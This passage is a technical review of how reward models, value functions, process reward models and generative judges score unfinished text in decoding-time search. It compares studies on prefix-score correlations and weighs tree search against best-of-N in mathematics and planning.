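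Sun and colleagues' main example is a prompt that asks how to steal money from someone's bank account. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated 1,000 responses, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored each one after 256 tokens and again at the end. The best response, a refusal, scored 2.92 and then 8.19. Another, which began to explain how hackers work, scored −1.88 and then −0.50. Stopping every response that scored below 2.92 at 256 tokens would have kept the best one and saved 85.5% of the tokens. This figure was calculated in hindsight, since no one can know the right threshold in advance. But in a test of 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, Sun and colleagues also found positive correlations between the partial and final scores of responses to the same prompt.

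In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) used 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, and divided responses of up to 128 tokens into blocks of 32. They call their scorer a process reward model, but for these prompts it was a general preference model with 0.3 billion parameters.

| Prefix | Pearson correlation with final score | Kendall's tau |
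|---|---|---|
| First block (32 tokens) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| First three blocks (96 tokens) | 0.97 | 0.84 |

Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores. If no scores are tied, a tau of 0.42 means the prefix scores put 71% of pairs in the same order as the final scores, and a tau of 0.84 means they do so for 92%.

Some correlation is inevitable because the prefix is part of the finished response. If every token contributed to the score independently and with equal variance, a prefix containing a fraction $f$ of the tokens would have a correlation of $\sqrt{f}$ with the final score. That gives 0.50 for a quarter of the response and 0.87 for three quarters. The measured 0.51 for the first block is therefore about what we would expect from a scorer that doesn't predict the rest of the response at all. Such a scorer can still be useful for selecting a good first quarter.

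Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, argue that the scores are reliable if the text is cut in the right places. Their method, CARDS, works as follows:

1. The base policy writes until its uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy, passes a threshold. The segment ends just before that token, or after 32 tokens at most.
2. An ordinary reward model scores the whole prefix, including the new segment.
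3. The program always accepts the segment if the score $r$ is above a target $\tau$, and otherwise accepts it with probability $e^{(r-\tau)/\beta}$.
4. If it rejects the segment, the model writes another from the same point. The target rises as the response grows.

On HH-RLHF, Li and colleagues found that a reward model could tell preferred from rejected responses almost as accurately from prefixes cut in this way as from complete text. The prefix scores also correlated strongly with the final scores, and more so for longer prefixes. Li and colleagues conclude that a reward model approximates a value function at such points, so there is no need to train a separate value function.

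While developing TreeBoN, Qiu and colleagues tracked the reward model's score from sentence to sentence on 100 AlpacaFarm prompts and found large swings. In a response about statistical variance, the score dropped by 6.13 points at a sentence that introduced a formula and ended with a colon, then rose by 4.12 two lines later. Best-of-N had picked this response, but a search that compared prefixes just after the colon might have discarded it.

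The drop in score makes sense if the reward model treats the prefix as an entire answer, because an answer should not end with a colon. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because in a response about Python, the line "Example:" also ends with a colon and raised the score by 3.05.

Qiu and colleagues took several responses to one AlpacaFarm prompt, each up to 192 tokens long, and scored prefixes a third of that length. The prefix scores had "barely any correlation" with the scores of the full responses. The correlation was only slightly stronger for prefixes that ended at CARDS boundaries.

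### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Responses | Prefixes | Correlation with final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 100 AlpacaFarm prompts | 256 tokens in the main example | Positive |
| Quamar and colleagues | 50 HH-RLHF prompts, up to 128 tokens | 32 to 96 tokens | 0.51 to 0.97 |
| Li and colleagues | HH-RLHF, up to 128 tokens | Various lengths, cut at uncertain tokens | Strong |
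| Qiu and colleagues | One AlpacaFarm prompt, up to 192 tokens | One third of the response | Barely any |

The choice of segment explains little of the disagreement. Quamar and colleagues found clear correlations with fixed blocks, which can end anywhere, and CARDS boundaries hardly helped in Qiu and colleagues' test. Li and colleagues found that ending segments at full stops gave a slightly higher reward than the entropy rule (13.44 against 12.17) but took about 55% more generation. Some evidence suggests that badly placed cuts do harm. When CARDS processed four responses at once and cut them all at the same point, the average reward fell to 9.74, though GPT-4's rating of the responses fell only from 7.66 to 7.48.

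The reward model cannot be the main reason either, because Li and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter model in their correlation tests. Qiu and colleagues point out that CARDS was tested only on responses of up to 128 tokens, but their own responses were not much longer, and Sun and colleagues found a substantial correlation in their main example with prefixes of 256 tokens. The two correlations from AdaSearch show that how much of the response the prefix covers matters more, but then a third of a response should predict the final score at least as well as a quarter.

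How hard unfinished text is to score probably depends a good deal on the kind of text. HH-RLHF contains many harmful requests, and the first few words of a reply often show whether the model will refuse. Explanations of statistical variance tend to start alike and differ later. AdaSearch, a form of stepwise selection that uses more candidates in the early blocks (for example 64, 32, 16 and 8), benefits when openings are informative. On HH-RLHF, with GPT-4.1 judging harmlessness, this schedule beat a single sample from Llama-3.1-8B 81% of the time. Using the same number of candidates in every block won 76% of the time, and best-of-30, which generates as many tokens, won 69%.

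Quamar and colleagues also cite the wider spread of scores in early blocks as a reason to concentrate on them. The variance among candidates' scores fell by nearly half from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. However, later candidates in AdaSearch share a longer prefix, so their scores would be closer together even if every block mattered equally.

A search chooses among responses to one prompt, so only the correlation within a prompt is relevant, but Li and colleagues appear to have combined all their prompts when calculating theirs. In an invented example, suppose that replies to a harmless question score about 5 halfway and 8 at the end, and replies to a harmful one score about −2 and −1. The correlation across both questions would be almost perfect, even if the partial scores did not predict which reply to the same question would end up better. The correlations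 from Sun and colleagues do not have this problem.

The results are easiest to reconcile if partial scores usually predict final scores to some degree, but not for every prompt. Qiu and colleagues may have picked a prompt where partial scores were not predictive. One prompt is weak evidence against 100 from the same dataset, although their sentence-by-sentence results show that scores can change sharply within a good response.

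The more strictly a method selects, the more closely partial scores must correlate with final scores. Suppose 1,000 candidates have normally distributed partial and final scores with a correlation of 0.5. If the program drops the half with the lower partial scores, the candidate with the best final score survives about 97% of the time. If the program keeps only the prefix with the highest partial score, it keeps the best candidate less than 5% of the time. The expected final score of that prefix is still above average, but by only half as much as the best candidate's.

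Speculative rejection can therefore work with scores that are too weak for stepwise selection. Such weak scores may be why TreeBoN's tree barely improved on best-of-N when an ordinary reward model scored the prefixes. Qiu and colleagues also compared speculative rejection and CARDS with best-of-16 at equal computation, and both had win rates between 49% and 51%. Even perfect predictions would have gained speculative rejection very little, because the settings allowed it only 19 candidates instead of 16.

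All these correlations compare a reward model's scores for partial responses with its own scores for finished ones, so they don't measure whether the responses are true. If a reward model gives higher scores to a confident tone, a confident falsehood will score well both before and after it is finished. The correlation will then be high, but the search will reliably find confident falsehoods.

### Judging truth before a claim is complete

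Scoring unfinished text for truth raises difficulties that scoring it for general quality may not. No experiments seem to isolate these difficulties, so most of the examples here are invented.

An incomplete claim is neither true nor false. After the words "Einstein failed", a model might write "mathematics at school", which is false, or "the entrance exam to the Zurich polytechnic at sixteen", which is true. A scorer given just "Einstein failed" can only estimate which ending is more likely. Tokens and fixed-length chunks often end in the middle of a claim.

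The CARDS rule may make this problem worse for factual text. In one of the main settings, its threshold is an entropy of 3, about the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. If the model has not learned who designed a bridge, its uncertainty may exceed this threshold right after "The bridge was designed by". The segment then ends there, and the reward model scores the sentence without the name that will make it true or false. The name is scored only with the next segment. Such cuts happen most often for the facts that the model is least certain about.

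Later words can also change whether an earlier statement is true. "No mammals lay eggs" is false, but "No mammals lay eggs except the platypus and the echidnas" is true. "Water boils at 100 °C" is acceptable for ordinary conditions, but adding "at any altitude" makes it false. Scoring whole sentences solves both cases, but it doesn't help when the correction comes in the next sentence, as in "Einstein failed mathematics at school. At least, that is the popular story, but his marks were excellent." A search that judges the first sentence alone would drop this answer, even though the complete answer rejects the myth.

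Whether an opening is misleading can depend on text that the model has not yet written. In TreeBoN's unicorn example, one opening stated that people in medieval times believed unicorns were easy to catch, because artists and legends presented them as gentle. It scored low, and Qiu and colleagues describe it as a hallucination. But a statement about what people believed can be true even if unicorns never existed, and one continuation went on to call the story a myth. The opening itself never said that unicorns were imaginary, though, and another continuation simply added more legends.

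Vague openings can score too high. "This is a fascinating question with a long history" contains almost nothing that could be false. Suppose a scorer estimates the probability that a prefix contains no false claims, and each claim is true with probability 0.9. A sentence with three claims then scores 0.73, one with a single claim scores 0.9, and one with none scores 1. If one in eight of the base policy's sentences makes no claims, a program that samples 8 candidates per round and always keeps the highest-scoring one would add such a sentence in about 66% of rounds.

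A value function is less likely to overrate an opening that makes no claims, because it takes later claims into account. If the answer must eventually make three claims, postponing them only delays the risk of error. But this protection works only if the scorer of complete responses penalises empty answers. If it rewards only the absence of falsehood, an empty opening that leads to an empty answer has the highest possible value.

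Prefixes of unequal length are hard to compare even when every sentence is complete. Li and colleagues found that longer prefixes tend to get higher rewards, which is why the target in CARDS rises with length. In speculative rejection, some responses are already complete when the program drops low-scoring ones, so it ranks final scores alongside partial scores. In the bank example, a short finished answer with a score of 4 would have ranked above the eventual best response, which had 2.92 at that point. Such misrankings do little harm as long as the program drops only the lowest-scoring responses. TreeBoN avoids these comparisons by using chunks of fixed length, and Qiu and colleagues note that its DPO score can only be used to compare responses of the same length.

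Scores for truth may favour short prefixes instead. If every sentence has a 95% chance of being true, a two-sentence prefix has a 90% chance of being entirely true and a four-sentence prefix has an 81% chance. The shorter prefix scores higher only because the model has written less. Best-first search kept returning to short prefixes for the same reason.

Averaging over sentences removes this advantage, but it also makes an error count for less in a longer prefix. One false sentence lowers the average to 50% in a two-sentence prefix but only to 90% in a ten-sentence prefix, so a search could offset an error by adding true sentences. Comparing prefixes with the same number of sentences avoids most of these effects, but not all, because one sentence may contain a single fact and another six.

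## How can a scorer be built for unfinished text?

A reward model trained on complete responses may give prefixes almost any score, so researchers have built scorers for unfinished text. The simplest method is to finish the text and score the result with an ordinary scorer. Other methods predict the final score without finishing the text, or score only what the model has written so far.

### Rollouts

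To score a prefix with rollouts, the base policy finishes it $K$ times, an ordinary scorer $r$ rates each finished response $y^{(k)}$, and the program takes the average:

$$\hat{V}(x, y_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x, y^{(k)})$$

This estimate is unbiased for any $K$, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the prefix's true value. A single estimate can still be far off. If finished responses are simply right or wrong, and a fraction $v$ of them are right, the standard error is $\sqrt{v(1-v)/K}$:

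| Rollouts | Error at a value of 0.5 | Error at a value of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Suppose one opening leads to a right answer 60% of the time and another 40%. With 8 rollouts each, a program that breaks ties at random picks the worse opening about 21% of the time. With 32 rollouts each, this falls to about 5%.

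Small numbers of rollouts work better when most prefixes are nearly certain to succeed or fail. *VinePPO* (2024), a method for training models on mathematics problems, uses 9 rollouts per prefix. Its estimates were within 0.05 of averages over 256 rollouts in 70 to 90% of cases. Nine rollouts cannot give estimates that precise for values near 0.5, so most of the prefixes must have had values close to 0 or 1.

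Rollouts take a lot of computation. In the five-sentence example, stepwise selection with 8 candidates per round generated 40 sentences. Scoring every unfinished candidate with 8 rollouts would add 640 more, and best-of-N could generate 136 complete responses with the same 680 sentences. But the rollouts are also complete responses, so the program can return the best of them if the search produces a poor one.

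*ReST-RL* (2025) reduces the computation by stopping each rollout after one step and averaging a learned value function over the resulting prefixes. If the next step leads to prefixes worth either 0.4 or 0.6, these values vary much less than final scores of 0 and 1, so the average needs fewer samples. Its proof assumes that the value function's errors are unbiased and independent of the text. If the function gives too high a value to a certain kind of step, more samples will not correct the error.

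### Value functions

A value function learns the average in advance, so that a search can score a prefix without finishing it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* describes two ways to train one. The first, based on an older method called FUDGE, samples a response from the base policy, scores it, and trains a network $V_\theta$ to predict this final score from every prefix:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\left(V_\theta(x, y_{1:t}) - r(x, y)\right)^2$$

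Each prefix thus gets a label from a single rollout, which is very noisy. But the prediction that minimises the average squared error is the mean, so with enough data the network learns the average over the base policy's continuations. The second way, CD-Q, replaces the noisy label with the network's own predictions one token later, weighted by the base policy's probabilities:

$$\text{target}_t = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid x, y_{1:t})\, V_\theta(x, y_{1:t}, z)$$

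The reward model supplies the target only at the end of the response. In a test that rewarded longer responses, CD-Q's predictions were less noisy than FUDGE's and worked much better for selecting blocks of text. But on pairs of complete responses from HH-RLHF, both value functions picked the preferred one 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training scores.

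Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, trained a scorer on text that people had already written and labelled, including two million comments rated for toxicity. The target for every prefix is the label $\hat{r}$ of the whole text, and later prefixes count for more:

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(V_t - \hat{r})^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

Here $V_t$ is the prediction after $t$ tokens and $l$ is the length of the text. The scorer processes text from left to right and stores its earlier computations, so it only has to process the newest token of each candidate. Using GPT-2 Small as the scorer added about 3% to the computation needed to run a 65-billion-parameter model. With the much smaller GPT-2 Large as the base policy, the total computation was 3.4 times that of ordinary generation.

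A learned value is an average over the continuations of the policy that produced the training data, so it holds only for that policy. Deng and Raffel's scorer learns how toxic a comment with a given opening usually is when a person writes it, and a language model may continue the same opening differently. Even so, the CD-Q scorers worked on two larger models without retraining, and did about as well as best-of-N. Those tests rewarded length, or helpfulness and harmlessness. A scorer for factual accuracy would probably be harder to transfer, because models differ in which facts they get right.

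A value function can also look accurate but be of little use for search. In the *VinePPO* experiments, a value network trained alongside the policy explained 70 to 90% of the variance in outcomes, usually a sign of good training. But for most of training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Perhaps the network could distinguish easy problems from hard ones, which helps explain variance across problems but not rank continuations of the same prefix.

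### Preference models trained on prefixes

People find fragments hard to compare, so Rashid and colleagues proposed reusing comparisons between complete responses. They assume that if people preferred one response to another, they would also prefer its prefix to the other's prefix of the same length, and they apply the usual Bradley–Terry loss to these pairs of prefixes.

Many of these labels are wrong, since a winning response may have started badly. But with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two scores gives the odds that a response with the first opening beats one with the second. The scorer then resembles a value function, except that the continuations come from the preference data rather than the base policy.

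*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this fails. An excellent response and two poor ones share opening P, while a mediocre response has opening Q. The dataset compares the mediocre response with each of the other three, and it loses to the excellent one but beats both poor ones. Opening Q therefore wins two of the three comparisons and gets the higher score, although only P leads to the excellent response. Scoring Q higher may be right if the base policy also continues P badly two times out of three. But the dataset may contain the two poor responses only because someone happened to collect them.

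Training the scorer on prefixes helped in the 2024 experiments. On summaries of Reddit posts, guidance with this scorer reached an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 when the scorer was trained on complete text and 2.2 for best-of-10. On the general instructions of UltraFeedback, it reached 0.21, compared with 1.15 for best-of-10. Scoring 10 candidate tokens at every position added less than half of the base policy's computation when the scorer was one-twentieth of the base policy's size, but 4.3 times the base policy's computation when the scorer was a little under half its size.

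The 2025 paper proposes a different scorer, FaRMA, which rates a prefix by its best continuation:

$$V(x, y_{1:i}) = \max_{z}\, V(x, y_{1:i}, z)$$

Training alternates between ordinary comparisons of complete responses and a squared penalty for violating this equation. The network scores every possible next token in one pass, so finding the maximum takes little computation. With ideal training, no prefix scores higher than a prefix of the best response. On 100 summaries, FaRMA reached a reward of 2.05 in 5 minutes, while the 2024 method reached 1.56 in 31 minutes. On 50 dialogues, the rewards were 1.80 and 1.63, a difference well within the margin of error. Rashid and colleagues did not compare FaRMA with best-of-N.

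They argue that a prefix's score should not depend on the base policy. But the base policy still has to write the rest, and it may rarely find the best continuation. In another of their examples, opening A is equally likely to lead to a response worth 6 or one worth −6, while opening B always leads to a response worth 4. FaRMA would prefer A. If the program generates only one continuation, B is better, because its expected score is 4 and A's is 0. A becomes better if the program samples at least three continuations and can reliably pick the best, since its expected score is then at least 4.5.

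For factual text, rating a prefix by its best continuation may also score a false opening nearly as high as a true one, because almost any false opening could in principle continue with "but this is a myth".

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained the best-known early example on human labels. People marked each step in solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a poor suggestion that was technically valid. Training used the labels only up to the first incorrect step. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

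In a single pass over the text, the model gives the probability $p_k$ that each step $k$ is correct. The product of these probabilities, $\prod_k p_k$, estimates the probability that there are no mistakes so far. Because human labels are expensive, Lightman and colleagues mostly asked people to label wrong solutions that the current scorer rated highly. In a simulation where a large scorer replaced the people, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

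*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labellers with rollouts. A model completes the solution 8 times from each step, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. The step's soft label is the fraction of these answers that are correct, and its hard label is 1 if any of them is correct and 0 otherwise. Hard labels from 4 rollouts agreed with human labels on 86% of the 160 steps checked.

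More rollouts made the hard labels less accurate, because a model sometimes recovers from a mistake. If it recovers 10% of the time after a wrong step, that step has a 34% chance of being labeled correct with 4 rollouts and a 97% chance with 32.

Labelling each step of a 16-step solution with 8 rollouts takes 128 rollouts in total. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes OmegaPRM, which needs fewer rollouts because it searches only for the first wrong step. If rollouts from step 8 can still reach the right answer, the method searches the second half next. Otherwise, it searches the first half. Repeating this finds the step in about 4 checks, or 32 rollouts.

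### Correct steps and steps that lead to correct answers

Human labels record whether a step is correct, while rollout labels estimate whether it leads to a correct answer. The two can disagree when a step contains an arithmetic slip that does not affect the final answer. They can also disagree when a step is correct but the problem is so difficult that the model finishes it correctly only 10% of the time. All 8 rollouts then fail with probability 43%, and if they do, the step gets a hard label of 0.

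Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how much the difference matters. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of labels and compared the resulting scorers on two tests. In the first, ProcessBench, the scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. The F1 score combines the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer finds this step with the share of flawless solutions it accepts. The second test was best-of-8, judged only by the final answer.

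| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders, although the best-of-8 differences are small and majority voting beat all three scorers with 66.2%. Rollout labels did worst on hard problems. On competition problems from OlympiadBench, the scorer trained on them accepted only 41% of the flawless solutions, compared with 87% for the scorer trained on human labels. We would expect this if rollouts had given negative labels to many correct steps on hard problems.

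Scorers trained on rollout labels are also poor at detecting mistakes that do not change the final answer. Zhang and colleagues tested scorers on solutions with a correct final answer and at least one wrong step. A scorer trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the first wrong step in about 4% of these solutions, compared with 38% for one trained on human labels. This is a serious weakness for truthfulness, because a response can reach the right conclusion and still contain false statements.

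Combining the two kinds of automatic label helps. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the rollout labels and the judge's labels marked the error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and a scorer trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on a larger filtered set reached an F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6%.

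The two kinds of score also need to be combined differently across steps. Probabilities that individual steps are correct can be multiplied, but chances of reaching a correct answer should not be, because each one already takes the earlier steps into account. If a solution has a 50% chance of success after each of three steps, its chance is still 50%, whereas multiplying would give 12.5%. For scorers trained on rollouts, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone worked better than the product or the minimum.

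Like value functions, process reward models trained on rollouts can become outdated when the policy changes. When the Math-Shepherd scorer was used to select among Mistral-7B's solutions to MATH-500 problems, accuracy was 37.3%, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After reinforcement learning had improved the model, accuracy was 41.1% with the scorer and 42.3% with majority voting. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the scorer was no longer good enough for the stronger model.

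The definition of a "correct" step can also vary. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into the formal language Lean and labels it by whether a proof checker accepts it. The labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. The translation can also fail, as in one example where a sound step got a negative label because the Lean version referred to a theorem in the wrong form.

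### Judges that reason before scoring

Most process reward models go straight from the text to a number. Since 2025, several groups have trained generative judges, which write out an analysis first. The judge in *StepWiser* (2025) learns from step labels based on checked final answers. The one in *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) reads a prefix, writes a rationale and then predicts a grade from A to D. The score is the average of the grade weights under the judge's probabilities:

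$$\text{score} = 1 \cdot p_A + \tfrac{2}{3}\, p_B + \tfrac{1}{3}\, p_C + 0 \cdot p_D$$

If the judge gives A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%, for example, the score is 0.83.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge without any step labels. The judge generates reasoning, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is right, but only the prediction earns a reward. Checking the steps should help the judge predict the outcome, so it should learn to check them properly. It may not learn this if it can recognise wrong answers in some other way. The judge reads complete solutions, so using it in a search would require adapting it to prefixes.

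There is good evidence that reasoning helps. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, prompted to act as a scorer without special training, reached a ProcessBench F1 of 87.9. Their own best scorer, with 72 billion parameters, reached 78.3, and GPT-4o reached 61.9. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also reports that generative judges cope better with unfamiliar data. The main disadvantage is the computation needed to write an analysis for every candidate. If the analysis is longer than the segment, scoring may take more computation than generating the text.

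### The model's own probabilities and judgement

A model tuned on preferences can act as a scorer without step labels. As in TreeBoN, the score comes from the log ratios between the tuned model and the model before tuning, here summed over the tokens of a step. The model can also be tuned on labels for right and wrong final answers. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), PRIME obtains its step scores this way and keeps updating the scorer with new responses from the policy. These updates should reduce the problem of outdated scorers. Each score requires running two models over the text, but no rollouts.

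Unless the tuning was ideal, the log ratios may also reflect changes in style. Zhang and colleagues tested EurusPRM, a 7-billion-parameter scorer of this kind. Its better version had an F1 of 31.3 on ProcessBench and accepted fewer than half of the flawless solutions. In best-of-8 it reached 62.0%, about 4 points below majority voting.

The base policy can also judge its own prefix. A program asks the policy whether the text so far is correct and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. *PRISM* (2026) uses a more detailed prompt, which has a model without special training mark each step of a solution as +1, 0 or −1. A step that depends on an earlier wrong step also gets −1.

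A model can sometimes detect its own mistakes, as GPT-4 did in the study of snowballing errors. But a model that has learned a common misconception is likely to both write and approve it. Prompted judges may also be too lenient. On problems from Omni-MATH, a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model accepted 96% of the flawless solutions but found the first error in only 19% of the flawed ones.

### Training for truthfulness

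Most of these scorers were developed for math problems, where a program can check the final answer. An open-ended question, such as why the Moon has phases, has no such check. Rollouts and value functions would need a substitute, such as comparing each claim with Wikipedia as in FActScore, and any errors in that substitute would carry over to the scores for prefixes.

Labelling individual sentences avoids having to check a finished answer, but the labeller has to know the facts. *VersaPRM* (2025), a process reward model for subjects beyond mathematics, counts a step as good only if it is accurate and easy to verify from common knowledge or a quick reference, and as bad if verifying it takes extensive effort. This rule keeps guesses out of the labels, but a scorer trained on them may learn to reject true but obscure facts.

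The labels are also less reliable for some kinds of text than for others. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses labels from a language model to train a scorer for systems that search for documents before answering. A stronger model checked some of these labels. Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the labeller had to decide whether a thought added useful information.

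| Scorer | What it needs | What its number means | Could it be trained for truthfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | A scorer for finished text and several continuations of each prefix | Average final score if the base policy continues | Needs no training, but the final scorer must measure truth |
| Value function | Many scored responses, ideally from the base policy | A prediction of that average | Yes, if an automatic fact-checker can score the responses |
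| Preference model trained on prefixes | Comparisons of complete responses | How often responses with this opening win | Yes, if the people comparing responses check the facts |
| Best-continuation model (FaRMA) | Comparisons of complete responses | Score of the best possible continuation | Poorly suited, because later text can correct a false opening |
| Process reward model, human labels | People who judge each step | Probability that the step is correct | Yes, sentence by sentence, but at high cost |
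| Process reward model, rollout labels | Questions with known answers, and rollouts | Chance of reaching the right answer | Only partly, because it misses falsehoods that don't affect the answer |
| Generative judge | A capable model, often with step or outcome labels | The judge's grade after reasoning | Yes, if the judge knows the facts or can look them up |
| Tuned model's probabilities | The model before and after tuning | How much tuning raised the probability of the text | Yes, if the tuning data reward true answers |
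| Model's own judgement | Only a prompt | The model's confidence in its own text | Needs no training, but misses the model's own misconceptions |

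## Does search over partial solutions beat best-of-N in mathematics and planning?

Mathematics and programming allow the cleanest comparisons between tree search and best-of-N, because a program can check the final answer without relying on a judge's preferences. In most of these comparisons, tree search is about as accurate as best-of-N but uses more computation. It does better when the scorer is very accurate, and some recent methods also outperform best-of-N by allocating a fixed amount of computation more carefully.

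### Early results

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) suspected that the best method depends on how hard a problem is for the model. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems, sorted into five difficulty levels by the model's success rate over 2,048 attempts. A process reward model trained on rollouts scored the steps. For each level, they picked the search method and settings that worked best.

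This adaptive strategy clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, and at some points nearly beat it with a quarter of the computation. On the hardest problems, extra computation hardly helped. The result is stronger evidence for adapting the method to the problem than for search itself, since best-of-N was among the methods the strategy could choose. Snell and colleagues also did not count the computation used for the 2,048 attempts per problem.

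*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best strategy also depends on the base policy and the process reward model. With a well-chosen strategy, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500. Results from one base policy and one reward model may therefore not hold for others.

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate a scorer must be before tree search beats best-of-N, which they call re-ranking. Their base policy, CodeLlama-13B, wrote its plans as database queries or short Python programs. The search repeatedly took the highest-scoring unfinished program and added a clause or a line. It completed each new version with rollouts and gave that version the highest score any rollout received.

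To control the scorer's accuracy, they simulated a scorer that knew the right answer. It returned the true score $s$ with probability $\tau$ and the reversed score $1-s$ otherwise. If true scores are 0 or 1 and a coin toss settles ties, $\tau$ is also the probability that the scorer ranks a correct program above a wrong one.

Tree search did worse than best-of-N on all three datasets when the scorer's accuracy, $\tau$, was 0.8 or lower. At 0.9, its performance rose sharply and it began to outperform best-of-N. The threshold is probably so high because the search keeps the highest score among several rollouts. If a line of code leads to five rollouts that are all wrong, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score by mistake is 67% at $\tau = 0.8$ and still 41% at $\tau = 0.9$.

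Few language models of the time were that accurate. The table shows how often each model scored a correct program above a wrong one. Spider and Bird are sets of database questions, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Scorer | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

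Feedback from the environment raised the scorers' accuracy by up to 30 points on the database questions and 8 points on mathematics. Even with these scorers, tree search gained almost nothing over best-of-N and took at least 10 to 20 times as long, mainly because of the rollouts. Dropping the rollouts would have saved time, but in a preliminary test the language models did poorly at scoring unfinished programs directly.

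Even with a perfect scorer, tree search missed 25 questions on Bird that a method that revises complete programs got right. In 12 of them, the search had chosen wrongly between unfinished programs with equal scores. Every step scores zero until some rollout happens to be correct, so until then the search has nothing to guide it.

### A comparison on 23 sets of problems

Process reward models have improved since then, and in October 2025 Cinquin and colleagues tested whether they are now good enough. Their base policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and their scorer was its companion process reward model, which also has 7 billion parameters. They used 23 sets of problems, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics.

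| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes with 6 continuations each | 71.9% |
| Stepwise selection, 6 candidates | 71.6% |
| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| Stepwise selection, 20 candidates | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| Coverage of 8 solutions | 79.8% |

Best-of-8 scored about 7 points below its coverage, a much larger gap than those between most of the methods. Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but they used 2.5 and 11 times as many tokens, respectively. Stepwise selection was significantly worse, though by less than 2 points.

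Best-first search finished only 53% of its solutions but was right 46% of the time, so the answers it reached were usually correct. It probably finished the easier problems.

The average for MCTS is somewhat misleading because of one set, multiple-choice science questions from MMLU, on which it scored 31.7%, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that set, MCTS would average 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%. Search also looks better on the hardest problems. On the 60 problems from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, MCTS solved 15, beam search 14 and best-of-8 9. The eight independent solutions included a correct one for 13 problems, so best-of-8 would have solved fewer problems than either search even with a perfect scorer. These are small numbers, and best-of-20, which would use about as many tokens as beam search, might have found the same solutions.

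Cinquin and colleagues also tried to improve stepwise selection. Their version samples candidates for each step until the expected rise in the score is too small to justify another sample. This should have helped if the score accurately measured a step's value, but the better of two settings reached only 71.4%. Raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 in ordinary stepwise selection didn't help either. More candidates give the search higher-scoring steps, so those steps were probably no better.

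### Scores are less reliable far from the answer

To find out why, Cinquin and colleagues measured the correlation between the process reward model's score and whether the final answer was correct. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier, so the scores accounted for about 25% and 14% of the variation in correctness, respectively.

Some decline is unavoidable because the outcome is still undecided at an early step. Suppose half of all openings lead to a right answer 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Even a perfect value function would then have a correlation of only 0.4 with correctness. The decline alone doesn't prove that the scorer is poor, but together with the failure of extra candidates to help, it suggests that early scores are often wrong. The correlations were also higher on GSM8K and MATH, which the scorer was trained on, than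 on the other sets, except at steps more than about 30 from the end.

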